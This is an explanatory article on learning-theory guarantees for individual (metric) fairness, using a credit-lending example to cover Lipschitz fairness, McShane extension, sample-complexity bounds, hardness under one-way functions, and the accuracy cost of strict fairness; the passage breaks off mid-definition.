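# Generalisation bounds for individual fairness when the similarity metric is known

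## What does it mean for individual fairness to generalise?

Individual fairness requires automated decisions to treat two people similarly if they are alike for the purpose of the decision. A function called the similarity metric specifies how alike any two people are. Group fairness, the other main family of standards, compares averages across groups, such as the approval rates of men and women, so a decision-maker can meet those averages while treating particular people arbitrarily. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave individual fairness its mathematical form, for a fixed list of people. Machine learning instead fits a rule to records of past cases, called the sample, and then applies the rule to new people. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far the rule's behaviour on new people can depart from its behaviour on the sample.

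Suppose a lender decides on personal loans. A regulator has published a measure of the distance between two applicants, which is the gap between their credit scores divided by 200, capped at 1. Applicants with scores of 700 and 660 are therefore 0.2 apart. The lender has records of 5,000 past applicants, including whether each one repaid. It needs a rule for next year's applicants that predicts repayment well and treats applicants similarly when the regulator's distance between them is small.

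### The condition, and why predictors are probabilistic

Write X for the domain, the set of all possible applicant records, and h(x) for the probability that the lender approves applicant x. The function h is a predictor. The metric d assigns each pair a number from 0 (they must be treated alike) to 1 (no restriction). For a decision with two outcomes, Dwork and colleagues' condition is

|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x,x') for every pair x, x' in X.

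Rothblum and Yona (2018) call this perfect metric-fairness in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, the central work on generalisation under a known metric. Under this definition, the approval probabilities of the applicants with scores of 700 and 660 may differ by at most 20 percentage points. Two applicants with the same score must have the same probability, whatever else is in their files.

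The original definition is a little more general. It allows any set of outcomes and compares two people's outcome distributions by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With two outcomes, this reduces to |h(x) − h(x')|. Mathematicians call this kind of constraint a Lipschitz condition, and Zhao and Ng (2026) still call it the "canonical formulation" in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*. Dwork and colleagues use the word "metric" more loosely than mathematicians do. They require d to be non-negative, symmetric and zero between a person and themselves, but not to satisfy the triangle inequality.

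Each applicant gets a yes or a no, but h gives probabilities because a rule that only answers yes or no would have to treat everyone the same to be exactly fair. Such a rule has h equal to 0 or 1, so two applicants who get different answers differ by the full 1. Under the regulator's metric, any two applicants fewer than 200 points apart would therefore have to get the same answer. An applicant at 500 must get the same answer as one at 690, who must get the same answer as one at 880, and steps like these force the same answer on everybody. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved a broader version in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. On a convex domain, where the points between any two possible records are also possible records, a random pick from a finite collection of yes-or-no rules cannot be exactly fair unless every rule in the collection gives everyone the same answer.

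If the lender flips a separate coin for each applicant, two identical applicants with h = 0.5 get different answers half the time. In a simple remedy that Wu and colleagues analyse, the lender draws one threshold r uniformly between 0 and 1 and approves everyone with h(x) ≥ r. Two applicants then get different answers only when r falls between their two probabilities, which happens with probability |h(x) − h(x')|, exactly the quantity that the metric limits. But the total number of approvals varies more than with separate coins. For example, if every applicant has h = 0.5, the lender approves either all of them or none.

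### A fixed list of people

Suppose for a moment that the lender only ever has to decide about n people whom it can list in advance. Let L(i,1) be the cost of approving person i and L(i,0) the cost of refusing. Dwork and colleagues find the best fair treatment by solving

$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_i\,L(i,1)+(1-h_i)\,L(i,0)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i-h_j\le d(i,j)\ \text{for all } i,j,\qquad 0\le h_i\le 1.$$

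The unknowns are the n approval probabilities. The objective and the constraints are linear in them, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Its size grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes. For 5,000 people, it has 5,000 unknowns and just under 25 million pairwise inequalities.

In an example with two applicants, the one with a score of 700 repaid, the one with 660 did not, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss. The total loss is (1 − h₁) + h₂ = 1 − (h₁ − h₂). Without the fairness constraint, the lender sets h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the loss is 0. With the constraint, the gap h₁ − h₂ is at most 0.2, so the total loss is at least 0.8, or an average of at least 0.4 per applicant.

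The solution to the program is a table with one number per person on the list, so it has no entry for a new applicant. The program also requires the losses L for everyone in advance, but a lender learns who repays only after lending. In a remark, Dwork and colleagues call the step from a subsample to the whole set an "additional challenge", but they do not pursue it.

Much applied work still measures individual fairness on the people in a given dataset. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) take pairs in a dataset and divide the difference in their predictions by the distance between them. They count a model as fair if the 0.99 quantile of these ratios is at most 1. This is a reasonable summary of the dataset, but showing that the next thousand people would produce a similar figure requires a separate argument.

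### A known metric and an unknown population

This theory assumes that the metric d is, in Rothblum and Yona's words, "fixed and known in its entirety". The learner can therefore evaluate d on any two records, whether they belong to past applicants, future applicants, or people the lender has invented for a check.

That is a strong assumption, and Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) drop it in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*. In their setting, a panel of experts scores a small random sample of pairs, and the learner knows nothing else about d. They note that when the universe of people is very large, even writing down a suitable metric for all pairs could be infeasible. For example, a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible answers, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs of them, far more than a panel could score. With so little access to d, the learner cannot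 guarantee metric fairness for every pair, so Kim and colleagues require only that similar subpopulations be treated similarly on average.

A formula avoids this problem because it can be applied to every pair. Full knowledge of the metric is therefore most plausible where a formula or score already exists. Rothblum and Yona mention credit scores, insurance risk scores and metrics specified by an external regulator. Dwork and colleagues add the combinations of grades and test scores that some colleges use for admissions. Dwork and colleagues want such metrics to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They also concede that justifying access to a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. A credit score may also reflect past discrimination.

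The lender's metric is simple enough that the lender could write fair rules by hand. Any rule based on the score alone is fair if the approval probability changes by at most half a percentage point per point of score. The general theory makes no assumption about the shape of d, so it cannot rely on fair rules being this easy to write.

The lender does not know who will apply next year or which of them will repay. In the standard model, past and future applicants are independent draws from one unknown distribution D over records and outcomes (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). D is the population, and the m past cases are the sample.

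### From the sample to the population

We start with accuracy because the fairness results borrow tools from its older theory. Let y be 1 if an applicant repaid and 0 otherwise. If we predict 1 with probability h(x) and 0 otherwise, the loss |h(x) − y| is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The average loss over the sample is the empirical error, and the average over the population, written err(h), is the true error. The lender cares about the true error but can compute only the empirical error.

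No learner can succeed on every population without some prior restriction. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of this "no free lunch" result: for any learner whose sample is smaller than half the domain, there is a population where some rule makes no errors at all, yet the learner's own rule has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So the lender fixes a hypothesis class H in advance, for instance all predictors that are linear in the applicant's features, and measures itself against the best member of H. Leslie Valiant introduced the resulting standard in 1984 under the name probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its "agnostic" form, which does not assume that H contains a perfect predictor, the learner must output an h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

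err(h) ≤ min over h' in H of err(h') + ε.

Both allowances are unavoidable. The failure probability δ covers the chance of drawing a very unrepresentative sample, such as the same applicant profile 5,000 times. The error ε covers details of the population that a finite sample misses even when it is reasonably representative.

The usual route to such a guarantee is uniform convergence: with high probability, empirical and true error are close for all predictors in H at once. Closeness for one predictor is easy. If the lender had fixed h before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the probability of a gap larger than ε by 2exp(−2mε²). But the lender chooses h after looking, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. For a finite class one can add up the failure probabilities of all its members, and the sum stays below δ once

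m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With a thousand candidate predictors and ε = δ = 0.05, 2,120 records are enough. With a million candidates, 3,501 are enough, so the lender's 5,000 would do. The predictor with the lowest empirical error then has a true error within 2ε of the best in H, because its true error exceeds its empirical error by at most ε, its empirical error is no higher than the best predictor's, and the best predictor's empirical error is within ε of its true error.

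Linear predictors form an infinite class, where counting fails. Rademacher complexity replaces the count. For a class F of real-valued functions and a sample z₁, …, z_m it is

$$\widehat{R}_m(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(z_i)\right],$$

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the flip of a fair coin. Averaging over samples as well gives R_m(F). The formula measures how well the best function in the class can line up with pure noise. If no function lines up well, then the class "cannot fit random noise well", as *Everywhere Learning* (2026) puts it, and a good fit to real data is unlikely to be luck.

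Two classes show the extremes:

- Constant predictors, h(x) = c with c between 0 and 1: the best choice is c = 1 when the signs average above zero and c = 0 otherwise, which gives exactly 1/4 for m = 2, about 0.04 for m = 100, and a value that shrinks like 0.4/√m.
- All functions from X to [0,1], on a sample of distinct people: the best choice is 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/2 however large the sample.

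The theorem that turns this number into a guarantee holds for functions with values between 0 and 1. In the form that Rothblum and Yona use, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

|population average of f − sample average of f| ≤ 2R_m(F) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The random signs come from a proof technique called symmetrisation, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes. The technique compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same population. Swapping a record between the two samples does not change the distribution of the gap, and each random swap acts as a random sign.

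To bound prediction error, we take F to be the set of losses |h(x) − y|. For constant predictors, these losses have the same complexity as the predictors, and with 5,000 records and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.03. For the class of all functions it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The VC dimension, an older measure of complexity, applies to yes-or-no classifiers. Rademacher complexity also covers real-valued functions, which predictors that output probabilities need, and it adapts to the observed sample. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) cites both advantages as reasons to formalise this theory in a proof-checking language.

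### Fairness is a property of pairs

Fairness alone can be achieved without learning from any data. A constant predictor gives everyone the same probability, so |h(x) − h(x')| = 0 and the condition holds for every metric and every population. If 80% of applicants repay, approving everyone and refusing everyone are both perfectly fair, but the first is wrong for 20% of applicants and the second for 80%. The condition limits differences in treatment but doesn't determine who should be treated better. Dwork and colleagues observe that one advertiser might target people with poor credit and another people with good credit, and both could satisfy the condition under the same metric. The problem becomes interesting only when the lender wants both fairness and accuracy.

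Fairness also differs from accuracy in that a violation involves two applicants rather than one. A lender makes an error when it predicts that an applicant will repay and the applicant defaults. But an approval probability of 0.3 can be judged fair or unfair only by comparing it with what similar applicants get, and it is unfair if one of them gets 0.9. Zhao and Ng call this kind of fairness an "edge-level" notion, after the lines that join points in a graph, and object that it does not identify which individual received the anomalous prediction.

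The lender can check a pair using only the two applicants' records, the predictor and the metric. It doesn't need repayment outcomes, so it can test fairness on applicants whose loans have years to run. However, the pairs in a sample overlap. A sample of 5,000 people contains 12,497,500 pairs, but each person appears in 4,999 of them, and at most 2,500 pairs can be chosen so that no two share an applicant. The pairs are therefore not independent draws, which both Hoeffding's inequality and the Rademacher bound assume.

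A predictor violates the fairness condition on some share of the pairs of people in the sample and some share of the pairs in the population. Fairness generalises over H if, with probability at least 1 − δ, these two shares are close for every predictor in H at once. The guarantee must cover every predictor because the lender will pick one that looks fair on its own records, and without uniformity that choice could produce what Rothblum and Yona call a "false facade" of fairness. Closeness is enough for approximate metric fairness, their weaker standard, which allows a small share of violations. It does not guarantee perfect fairness, which allows none, because a predictor with no violations in the sample may still have a small share of them in the population.

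## Can perfect fairness towards everyone be guaranteed from a sample?

A sample can miss a small group of people entirely, and then it contains no evidence about how a predictor treats them. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a sample of m people misses it with probability (1 − p)^m. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 people and a sample of 1,000, that probability is about 37%.

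The lender's 5,000 records will almost certainly include someone from a group of that size, since the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. The records can still miss smaller groups. Suppose applicants come from many towns, and 100 of these towns each supply, on average, one in every 5,000 applicants. The lender should expect its records to include nobody from about 37 of those 100 towns.

Suppose the lender's model approves applicants with a score of 700 with probability 0.8, but refuses everyone from one of the missing towns. Every pair in the records can still satisfy the fairness condition. In the population, however, an applicant from that town with a score of 700 has an approval probability of 0, while other applicants with the same score have 0.8, and the metric permits no difference between them. Rothblum and Yona use unrepresented groups like this one to explain why perfect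 fairness on a sample does not imply perfect fairness in the population. A larger sample only reduces the size of the groups it may miss, because a large sample of m applicants has about a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1/m of the population.

Perfect fairness depends only on the predictor and the metric, both of which the lender knows, whereas accuracy also depends on the unknown population. The lender can therefore try to build a predictor whose design guarantees perfect fairness to everyone, including people outside its sample.

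### Extending fair predictions to everyone

Suppose the lender has chosen approval probabilities v₁, …, v_m for the people in its sample, and these satisfy |vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ d(xᵢ,xⱼ) for every pair. Dwork and colleagues' linear program produces such values. For any person x, sampled or not, define

$$h(x)=\min\Big\{1,\ \min_{1\le i\le m}\big[v_i+d(x,x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Edward McShane published this construction in 1934. It requires d to obey the triangle inequality, d(x,x'') ≤ d(x,x') + d(x',x''). The resulting h is perfectly fair on the whole domain and agrees with the chosen values on the sample.

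The proof is short. At a sampled person xⱼ, the term with i = j equals vⱼ, and every other term vᵢ + d(xⱼ,xᵢ) is at least vⱼ because the chosen values are fair. So h(xⱼ) = vⱼ. For two arbitrary people x and x', write g for the inner minimum, before the cap at 1, and let i be the index that attains it at x'. Then

g(x) ≤ vᵢ + d(x,xᵢ) ≤ vᵢ + d(x',xᵢ) + d(x,x') = g(x') + d(x,x').

Swapping x and x' gives the same bound in the other direction, so |g(x) − g(x')| ≤ d(x,x'). Capping at 1 never increases the difference between two values, and no term is negative, so h is a fair predictor with values between 0 and 1.

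The lender's two applicants have scores of 700 and 660, and only the first repaid. One of the best fair solutions gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Given these values, McShane's formula gives the highest fair probability for every other applicant, and a mirror-image formula, max{0, maxᵢ [vᵢ − d(x,xᵢ)]}, gives the lowest.

| Credit score | Lowest fair probability | Highest fair probability |
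|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 660 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 680 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 740 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An applicant with a score of 680 must get exactly 0.5. At 500 the two records impose no restriction, and McShane's formula approves the applicant with certainty. This is perfectly fair but makes no commercial sense. The lender could instead average the two columns, since the average of two fair predictors is also fair. Either way, the formulas use only the metric and the sampled values, so an applicant's town cannot affect the prediction unless it affects the metric.

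The extension can fail without the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues do not require. Suppose Ann and Bob are at distance 1 from each other, and Carol is at distance 0.2 from each of them. If the sample contains only Ann and Bob, the lender may give Ann a probability of 0 and Bob a probability of 1. Then no probability works for Carol, because hers must be within 0.2 of both.

A metric that violates the triangle inequality can, in principle, be repaired. If the predictions for Ann and Carol may differ by at most 0.2, and so may those for Carol and Bob, then those for Ann and Bob may differ by at most 0.4, even if the metric allows that pair a larger difference. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest chain between the two people, capped at 1, gives a new metric that obeys the triangle inequality and permits exactly the same predictors. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah,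 2026) uses these shortest-path distances for a fixed pool of people. For a whole domain, though, the chains may run through any possible person, so finding the shortest one may be infeasible.

### How many records does accuracy need?

The extended predictor also fits the sample as well as any perfectly fair predictor can. Any such predictor's values on the sample satisfy the linear program's constraints, so its empirical error can't be lower than the program's optimum. The lender has therefore minimised empirical error over the class of all perfectly fair predictors. Only accuracy, not fairness, needs a generalisation bound, and that bound has to hold over this whole class.

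These predictors are the functions with Lipschitz constant 1 under d, which learning theorists studied for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) wanted to classify objects, such as strings of text, for which a distance is more natural than a list of features. They bounded the error using Rademacher complexity and showed that the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest known example, is one solution of their method when they place no further restrictions on the class of functions.

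*Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2011) came closer to the lender's problem. It minimises the average of |h(x) − y| on a sample subject to a limit on |h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)| for every pair. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no extra slack, this is the same linear program as Dwork and colleagues', which appeared that year too.

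The accuracy bound depends on the doubling dimension of the metric space. A ball is the set of all people within some radius of a given person. If λ is the smallest number such that every ball can be covered by λ balls of half its radius, the doubling dimension is D = log₂ λ. Covering an interval on a line takes two intervals of half the length, so a line has dimension 1. In ordinary space with k coordinates, the doubling dimension is proportional to k.

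The bound comes from replacing the infinite class with a finite one. Distances are scaled so that no two people are more than 1 apart, and ε is a fixed tolerance.

1. Cover the population with K balls of radius ε/8.
2. At the centre of each ball, allow only predictions that are multiples of ε/4, and extend each combination to everyone by McShane's method.
3. Every fair predictor is then within ε of one of the resulting functions at every point, and there are at most (8/ε)^K of them.

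In the previous section's formula for finite classes, the number of records needed is proportional to the logarithm of the class size, divided by ε². Here that logarithm is K ln(8/ε), so the number of records can be very large, because K, the number of balls, can be as large as (16/ε)^D. With ε = 0.1, K can reach 160 in one dimension, 25,600 in two and about 4 million in three.

These constants are loose, but tightening them wouldn't remove the growth. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) reports von Luxburg and Bousquet's result that the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz functions on a cube with p ≥ 3 dimensions shrinks like m^(−1/p). Ignoring constants, reaching a complexity of 0.1 takes 1,000 records in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. For comparison, the complexity of constant predictors shrinks like m^(−1/2).

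The 2013 paper improves the rate to roughly m^(−1/2) for yes-or-no classification, but the exponential dependence on D moves into a constant factor, which can be as large as (16L)^(D/2) for functions of Lipschitz constant L on a space of diameter 1. Gottlieb and colleagues also give a lower bound for the nearest-neighbour rule. When the sample is much smaller than (L + 1)^D, there is a population on which the rule's expected error stays above a fixed constant. The lender cannot directly use the faster rate, because it applies to the rule that answers yes when a Lipschitz function is positive and no otherwise, and a rule with such a jump is not perfectly fair.

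The relevant dimension is that of the fairness metric. An application form may have hundreds of fields, but the regulator's distance uses only the credit score, so for the lender the space is essentially a line. A metric that ignores irrelevant differences between people makes fair learning easier as well as more defensible. The data can also have a lower dimension than the space containing it. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) bounds the Rademacher complexity in terms of how closely the sample fits a low-dimensional set, and the bound does not depend on the full dimension.

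Gottlieb and colleagues cut the running time of their regression program from about m³ steps to nearly m by enforcing only a sparse subset of the constraints and accepting a small error. Anyone who wants exact fairness should be cautious about this method because, as they note, the fast predictions for two people may come from different functions, with no single nearly Lipschitz function that produces both. Evaluating McShane's formula exactly avoids this problem and takes one distance computation per record, or 5,000 for each new applicant.

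### When every predictor in the class is already fair

The lender can avoid the cost of many dimensions altogether if it works with a class H whose members all satisfy the constraint. Rothblum and Yona's linear predictors are an example. Put applicants' features in the unit ball and let

h(x) = (1 + ⟨w,x⟩)/2, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

For any two people, |h(x) − h(x')| = |⟨w, x − x'⟩|/2, which is at most ‖x − x'‖/2. If the regulator's metric is at least half the Euclidean distance, then every linear predictor in this class is perfectly fair, and the lender can choose the most accurate one without a fairness constraint. The Rademacher complexity of the class shrinks like 1/√m regardless of the number of features.

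This works because a short algebraic argument bounds the difference in treatment between any two people, whether or not they are in the sample. The argument requires a known relation between the metric and the distance between people's features. If two people are close under the metric but have features that are far apart, some linear predictors treat them very differently, and the lender has to find out which ones do.

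Perfect fairness towards everyone can be guaranteed from a sample if computing time is unlimited. For a finite domain and a finite class H, Rothblum and Yona describe a learner that checks every predictor in H on all possible pairs of people, discards any that ever violates the fairness condition, and returns the most accurate of the rest. The returned predictor is perfectly fair to everyone, and the learner needs no more records than ordinary learning does. But its running time grows exponentially with the length of the form, because the number of possible people does.

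### Metrics that hide the people who must be treated alike

Rothblum and Yona prove that for some metrics no learner can avoid this kind of search and still be useful. The obstacle is purely computational. In their example, learning is trivial without the fairness requirement, because a very simple predictor makes no errors.

In the simplified version, a person is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and the correct label is the first bit. The predictor w that outputs the first bit is linear and perfectly accurate.

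The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Here G turns n − 1 bits into 2n bits. A public string y of 2n bits determines the metric. For two different people x and x':

- If they have the same label, d(x,x') = 1.
- If they have different labels, record where their other n − 1 bits differ, as a string Δ with a 1 in each position of difference. If G(Δ) = y, then d(x,x') = 0.
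- In all other cases, d(x,x') = 1.

The learner receives y and the program for G, so it can quickly compute the distance between any two people. It therefore knows the metric in full, in the sense used throughout this theory.

The two families of metrics differ only in the origin of y. In family U, y = G(s) for a random seed s. Each person x has a hidden counterpart, obtained by flipping the first bit of x and the bits that s marks with a 1. The counterpart has the opposite label, but under the metric the two must get the same treatment. In family V, y is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2^(n−1) of the 2^(2n) possible strings, so for n = 100 the chance that a random y has a seed is below 10⁻³⁰. Without a seed, there are no counterparts, all distances between different people are 1, and every predictor is perfectly fair.

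Under a metric from U, a perfectly fair predictor must give a person and their counterpart the same probability c. One of them has label 1 and contributes an error of 1 − c, and the other has label 0 and contributes c, so their errors add up to 1 for every value of c. Since the whole population divides into such pairs, every perfectly fair predictor has a true error of exactly 1/2, however complicated it is. But under a metric from V, w is perfectly fair and has no error.

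A learner that could tell the families apart would return w under V and a constant under U. Suppose a polynomial-time learner finds a predictor with error clearly below 1/2 with probability α when it gets a metric from V. It must do so with almost the same probability when it gets a metric from U, because otherwise we could use it to break the generator. We would give it a string y, measure the error of the predictor it returns on random people, whose labels are their first bits, and guess from the error whether y came from a seed. Under U, any predictor with error below 1/2 is unfair to somebody. So a learner that is always perfectly fair must have α close to 0, and its error is near 1/2 even under V, where w was a fair choice.

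Data does not help, because with n = 100 the chance that 5,000 records include even one pair of counterparts is about 10⁻²³, so w passes every fairness check on the sample under both families. Trying every pattern Δ would answer the question, but there are 2⁹⁹ of them, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 20 trillion years.

The full theorem places people in the unit ball, with the last coordinate fixed at 1/2 or −1/2 so that the two labels are well separated. This separation matters because polynomial-time learners exist for the same task under approximate fairness, and they rely on it. Under a metric from U, w treats every person differently from their counterpart, but a randomly drawn pair are counterparts with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

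### What the extension does on these metrics

The extension given by McShane's formula can be computed in polynomial time and is perfectly fair for every metric that obeys the triangle inequality. The string metrics obey it as long as G never produces the same y from two different seeds. In the unit-ball version, people whose coordinates all have the same signs must also count as one person. Under these conditions, the theorem applies to the extension.

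Suppose the sample contains no counterparts, which is nearly certain. Then all distances between different sampled people are 1, so the linear program's constraints have no effect and its solution gives each sampled person their correct label. For a new person x under V, every distance d(x,xᵢ) is 1, so every term vᵢ + d(x,xᵢ) is at least 1 and the formula returns 1. Half of the people outside the sample have label 0, so the error is almost exactly 1/2.

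Under U the formula gives the same answers with a few exceptions. If x is the counterpart of a sampled person xᵢ, their distance is 0, so x gets the value vᵢ. This keeps the predictor fair but makes it wrong about x whenever vᵢ is 0, because x then has label 1. It still returns 1 for all other unseen people.

The doubling dimension explains the result. Under V, all 2ⁿ people are at distance 1 from each other, so covering them with balls of radius 1/2 takes one ball per person, and the doubling dimension is n. Every predictor is perfectly fair under V, and no learner can learn the class of all predictors from a small sample. The extension competes with that entire class, so it can't benefit from one very simple member being right. To compete only with a small class H, the learner must determine which members of H are fair, which here takes the exponential search.

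### One-way functions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and realistic metrics

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible share of inputs. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, so the proof needs no further assumption. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind because, as Rothblum and Yona note, perfectly fair learning would be tractable if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve.

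In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The proof was machine-checked, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A 2^o(n) running time grows more slowly than every exponential function of the problem's size n, but it need not be polynomial. For example, 2^√n is subexponential and still outgrows every polynomial. One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't contradict the theorem's assumption, though it might force a longer seed in a concrete example. Cryptographers treated the multiplication of large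 primes as a one-way function for decades while knowing subexponential methods of factoring. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would contradict the assumption, but P versus NP remains open.

A more serious limitation is that the metrics are, in Rothblum and Yona's words, "cryptographically contrived". No regulator would publish a rule that requires identical treatment for two applicants with unrelated files because a scrambled comparison of their answers matches a secret code. The metrics in U also require equal treatment for people who always have opposite outcomes, so no predictor that is fair under them can be accurate. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient, perfectly fair and competitive learner that works for *every* metric, but leaves open whether one exists for the metrics people would use.

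Rothblum and Yona leave this question to future work, but the results on Lipschitz functions give a partial answer. If a metric obeys the triangle inequality and has a fixed doubling dimension D, the linear program and McShane's formula together give a perfectly fair predictor. The covering bound shows that its error approaches that of the best perfectly fair predictor. The number of records and the running time are both polynomial in 1/ε, with an exponent that grows with D. The method is practical for a metric based on one credit score, and perhaps on two or three such scores, but not for one that weighs 20 features separately.

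### The price of strict fairness

Even with a convenient metric and plenty of data, a perfectly fair predictor will usually be less accurate than an unrestricted one. Two papers from 2026 measure parts of this loss of accuracy under known constraints.

Shah starts from scores that already exist and asks how far they must move. For a fixed pool of people, let ρ(u,v) be the shortest-path version of the permitted difference between persons u and v, capped at 1. The smallest possible value of the largest change to anyone's score is

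$$r=\frac12\max_{u,v}\big[\,|h_u-h_v|-\rho(u,v)\,\big]_+,$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. If the lender currently gives 0.9 to an applicant with a score of 700 and 0.5 to one with 660, the gap exceeds the permitted 0.2 by 0.2, and at least one of the two must move by 0.1. Moving both by 0.1 is enough. The formula extends this to the whole pool, with the worst pair setting the price. To find the new scores, Shah computes an upper and a lower envelope of the McShane kind and takes their midpoint.

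Small constraints add up along a chain. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If one neighbouring pair can differ by at most 1/6, some score must move by at least 1/12. If all three neighbouring pairs have that limit, the two ends can differ by at most 1/2, so some score must move by at least 1/4.

Applying the same formula to the whole population restates the hardness theorem. For the predictor w that reads the first bit, the required movement is 1/2 under a metric from U and 0 under nearly every metric from V. No polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether the required movement is 1/2 or 0.

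Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, measure how much reward is lost by requiring fairness towards everyone. In a contextual bandit, a decision-maker sees a person's features, chooses an action, and learns the result of that action only. Lending is an example, since a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Xue and colleagues consider two actions whose expected rewards are linear in the features. They require |p(x) − p(x')| ≤ L‖x − x'‖ for all possible people, where p(x) is the probability of choosing the first action for a person with features x, and a larger L makes the constraint looser.

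Without the fairness constraint, the best policy jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary where the two actions are equally good, but a fair policy has to rise gradually. Xue and colleagues prove that the best fair policy randomises only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary and otherwise agrees with the unconstrained one. Inside that strip, the two actions' expected rewards differ by at most order 1/L. The share of people in the strip is also of order 1/L, so the average loss is of order 1/L². They also prove that, once L is large enough, no fair policy can achieve a loss of smaller order.

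A one-dimensional case gives a sense of scale. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that approving an applicant earns x − 1/2 while refusing earns nothing. The unconstrained lender approves everyone above 1/2 and earns 1/8 per applicant on average. With a fair slope of L ≥ 1 centred on 1/2, the loss is

$$2\int_0^{1/(2L)} t\left(\tfrac12-Lt\right)dt=\frac{1}{24L^2}.$$

The lender gives up a third of its profit at L = 1 and a twelfth at L = 2. It loses all of its profit if the constraint forces it to treat everyone the same.

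Strict fairness also makes the best policy harder to learn. An unconstrained lender only needs to estimate the few numbers that describe the boundary. The best fair policy also depends on how many people stand on each side of the boundary at every point along it, because raising the approval probability there helps applicants on one side but reduces accuracy on the other. Xue and colleagues measure the total reward lost over T decisions compared with the best fair policy. With k features, the loss grows like √T for k ≤ 3 and like T^((k−2)/(k−1)) for k ≥ 4, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million decisions is 1,000 with three features, 10,000 with four and about 215,000 with ten.

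Their algorithm attains these rates and is perfectly fair at every step. It solves a linear program on the people seen so far and extends the solution by McShane's formula, but uses the result only on the estimated boundary. From there, it raises the probability of the first action as steeply as fairness allows on the side where that action is better, and lowers it as steeply on the other side. A lender using it would not approve applicants with a score of 500 just because it had no records of applicants with similar scores.

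Xue and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When distance is the sum of absolute differences in features and L is fixed below 1, no perfectly fair learner can achieve a better worst-case rate. The proof keeps the rewards fixed and varies only how densely people cluster near the boundary. These variations are hard to detect but require different fair policies. The heavy dependence on dimension therefore comes from trying to match the best perfectly fair policy, even when rewards are linear, and not from a defect in McShane's formula.

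On real data, the fairness constraint reduced accuracy only modestly. Xue and colleagues reduced two datasets to three features each and let their algorithm make 32,768 decisions. When they loosened the constraint from L = 0.25 to L = 4, accuracy rose from 74.31% to 76.76% at predicting whether people in the Adult census data earn over $50,000, and from 54.01% to 57.47% at predicting employment in the Jobs dataset. But about three quarters of the people in the original Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so guessing that everyone does would be nearly as accurate as any of these policies, and a strict constraint could not lower accuracy much. The distance between people also came from the data reduction, not from anyone's considered judgement of which people are alike.

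## Which weaker form of fairness can be guaranteed, and whom does it protect?

A sample can show that a predictor rarely treats people unfairly, but not that it never does. The share of pairs that violate the fairness condition is an average over the population, and a sample gives a good estimate of an average. If the lender's records contain nobody from a town that supplies one in 5,000 applicants, the pairs that include someone from that town make up only 0.04% of all pairs, so they can hardly change the overall rate. Rothblum and Yona therefore replace perfect fairness with a limit on the violation rate.

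### Two allowances

A predictor h is (α,γ)-approximately metric-fair if

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big[\,|h(x)-h(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\,\big]\le\alpha,$$

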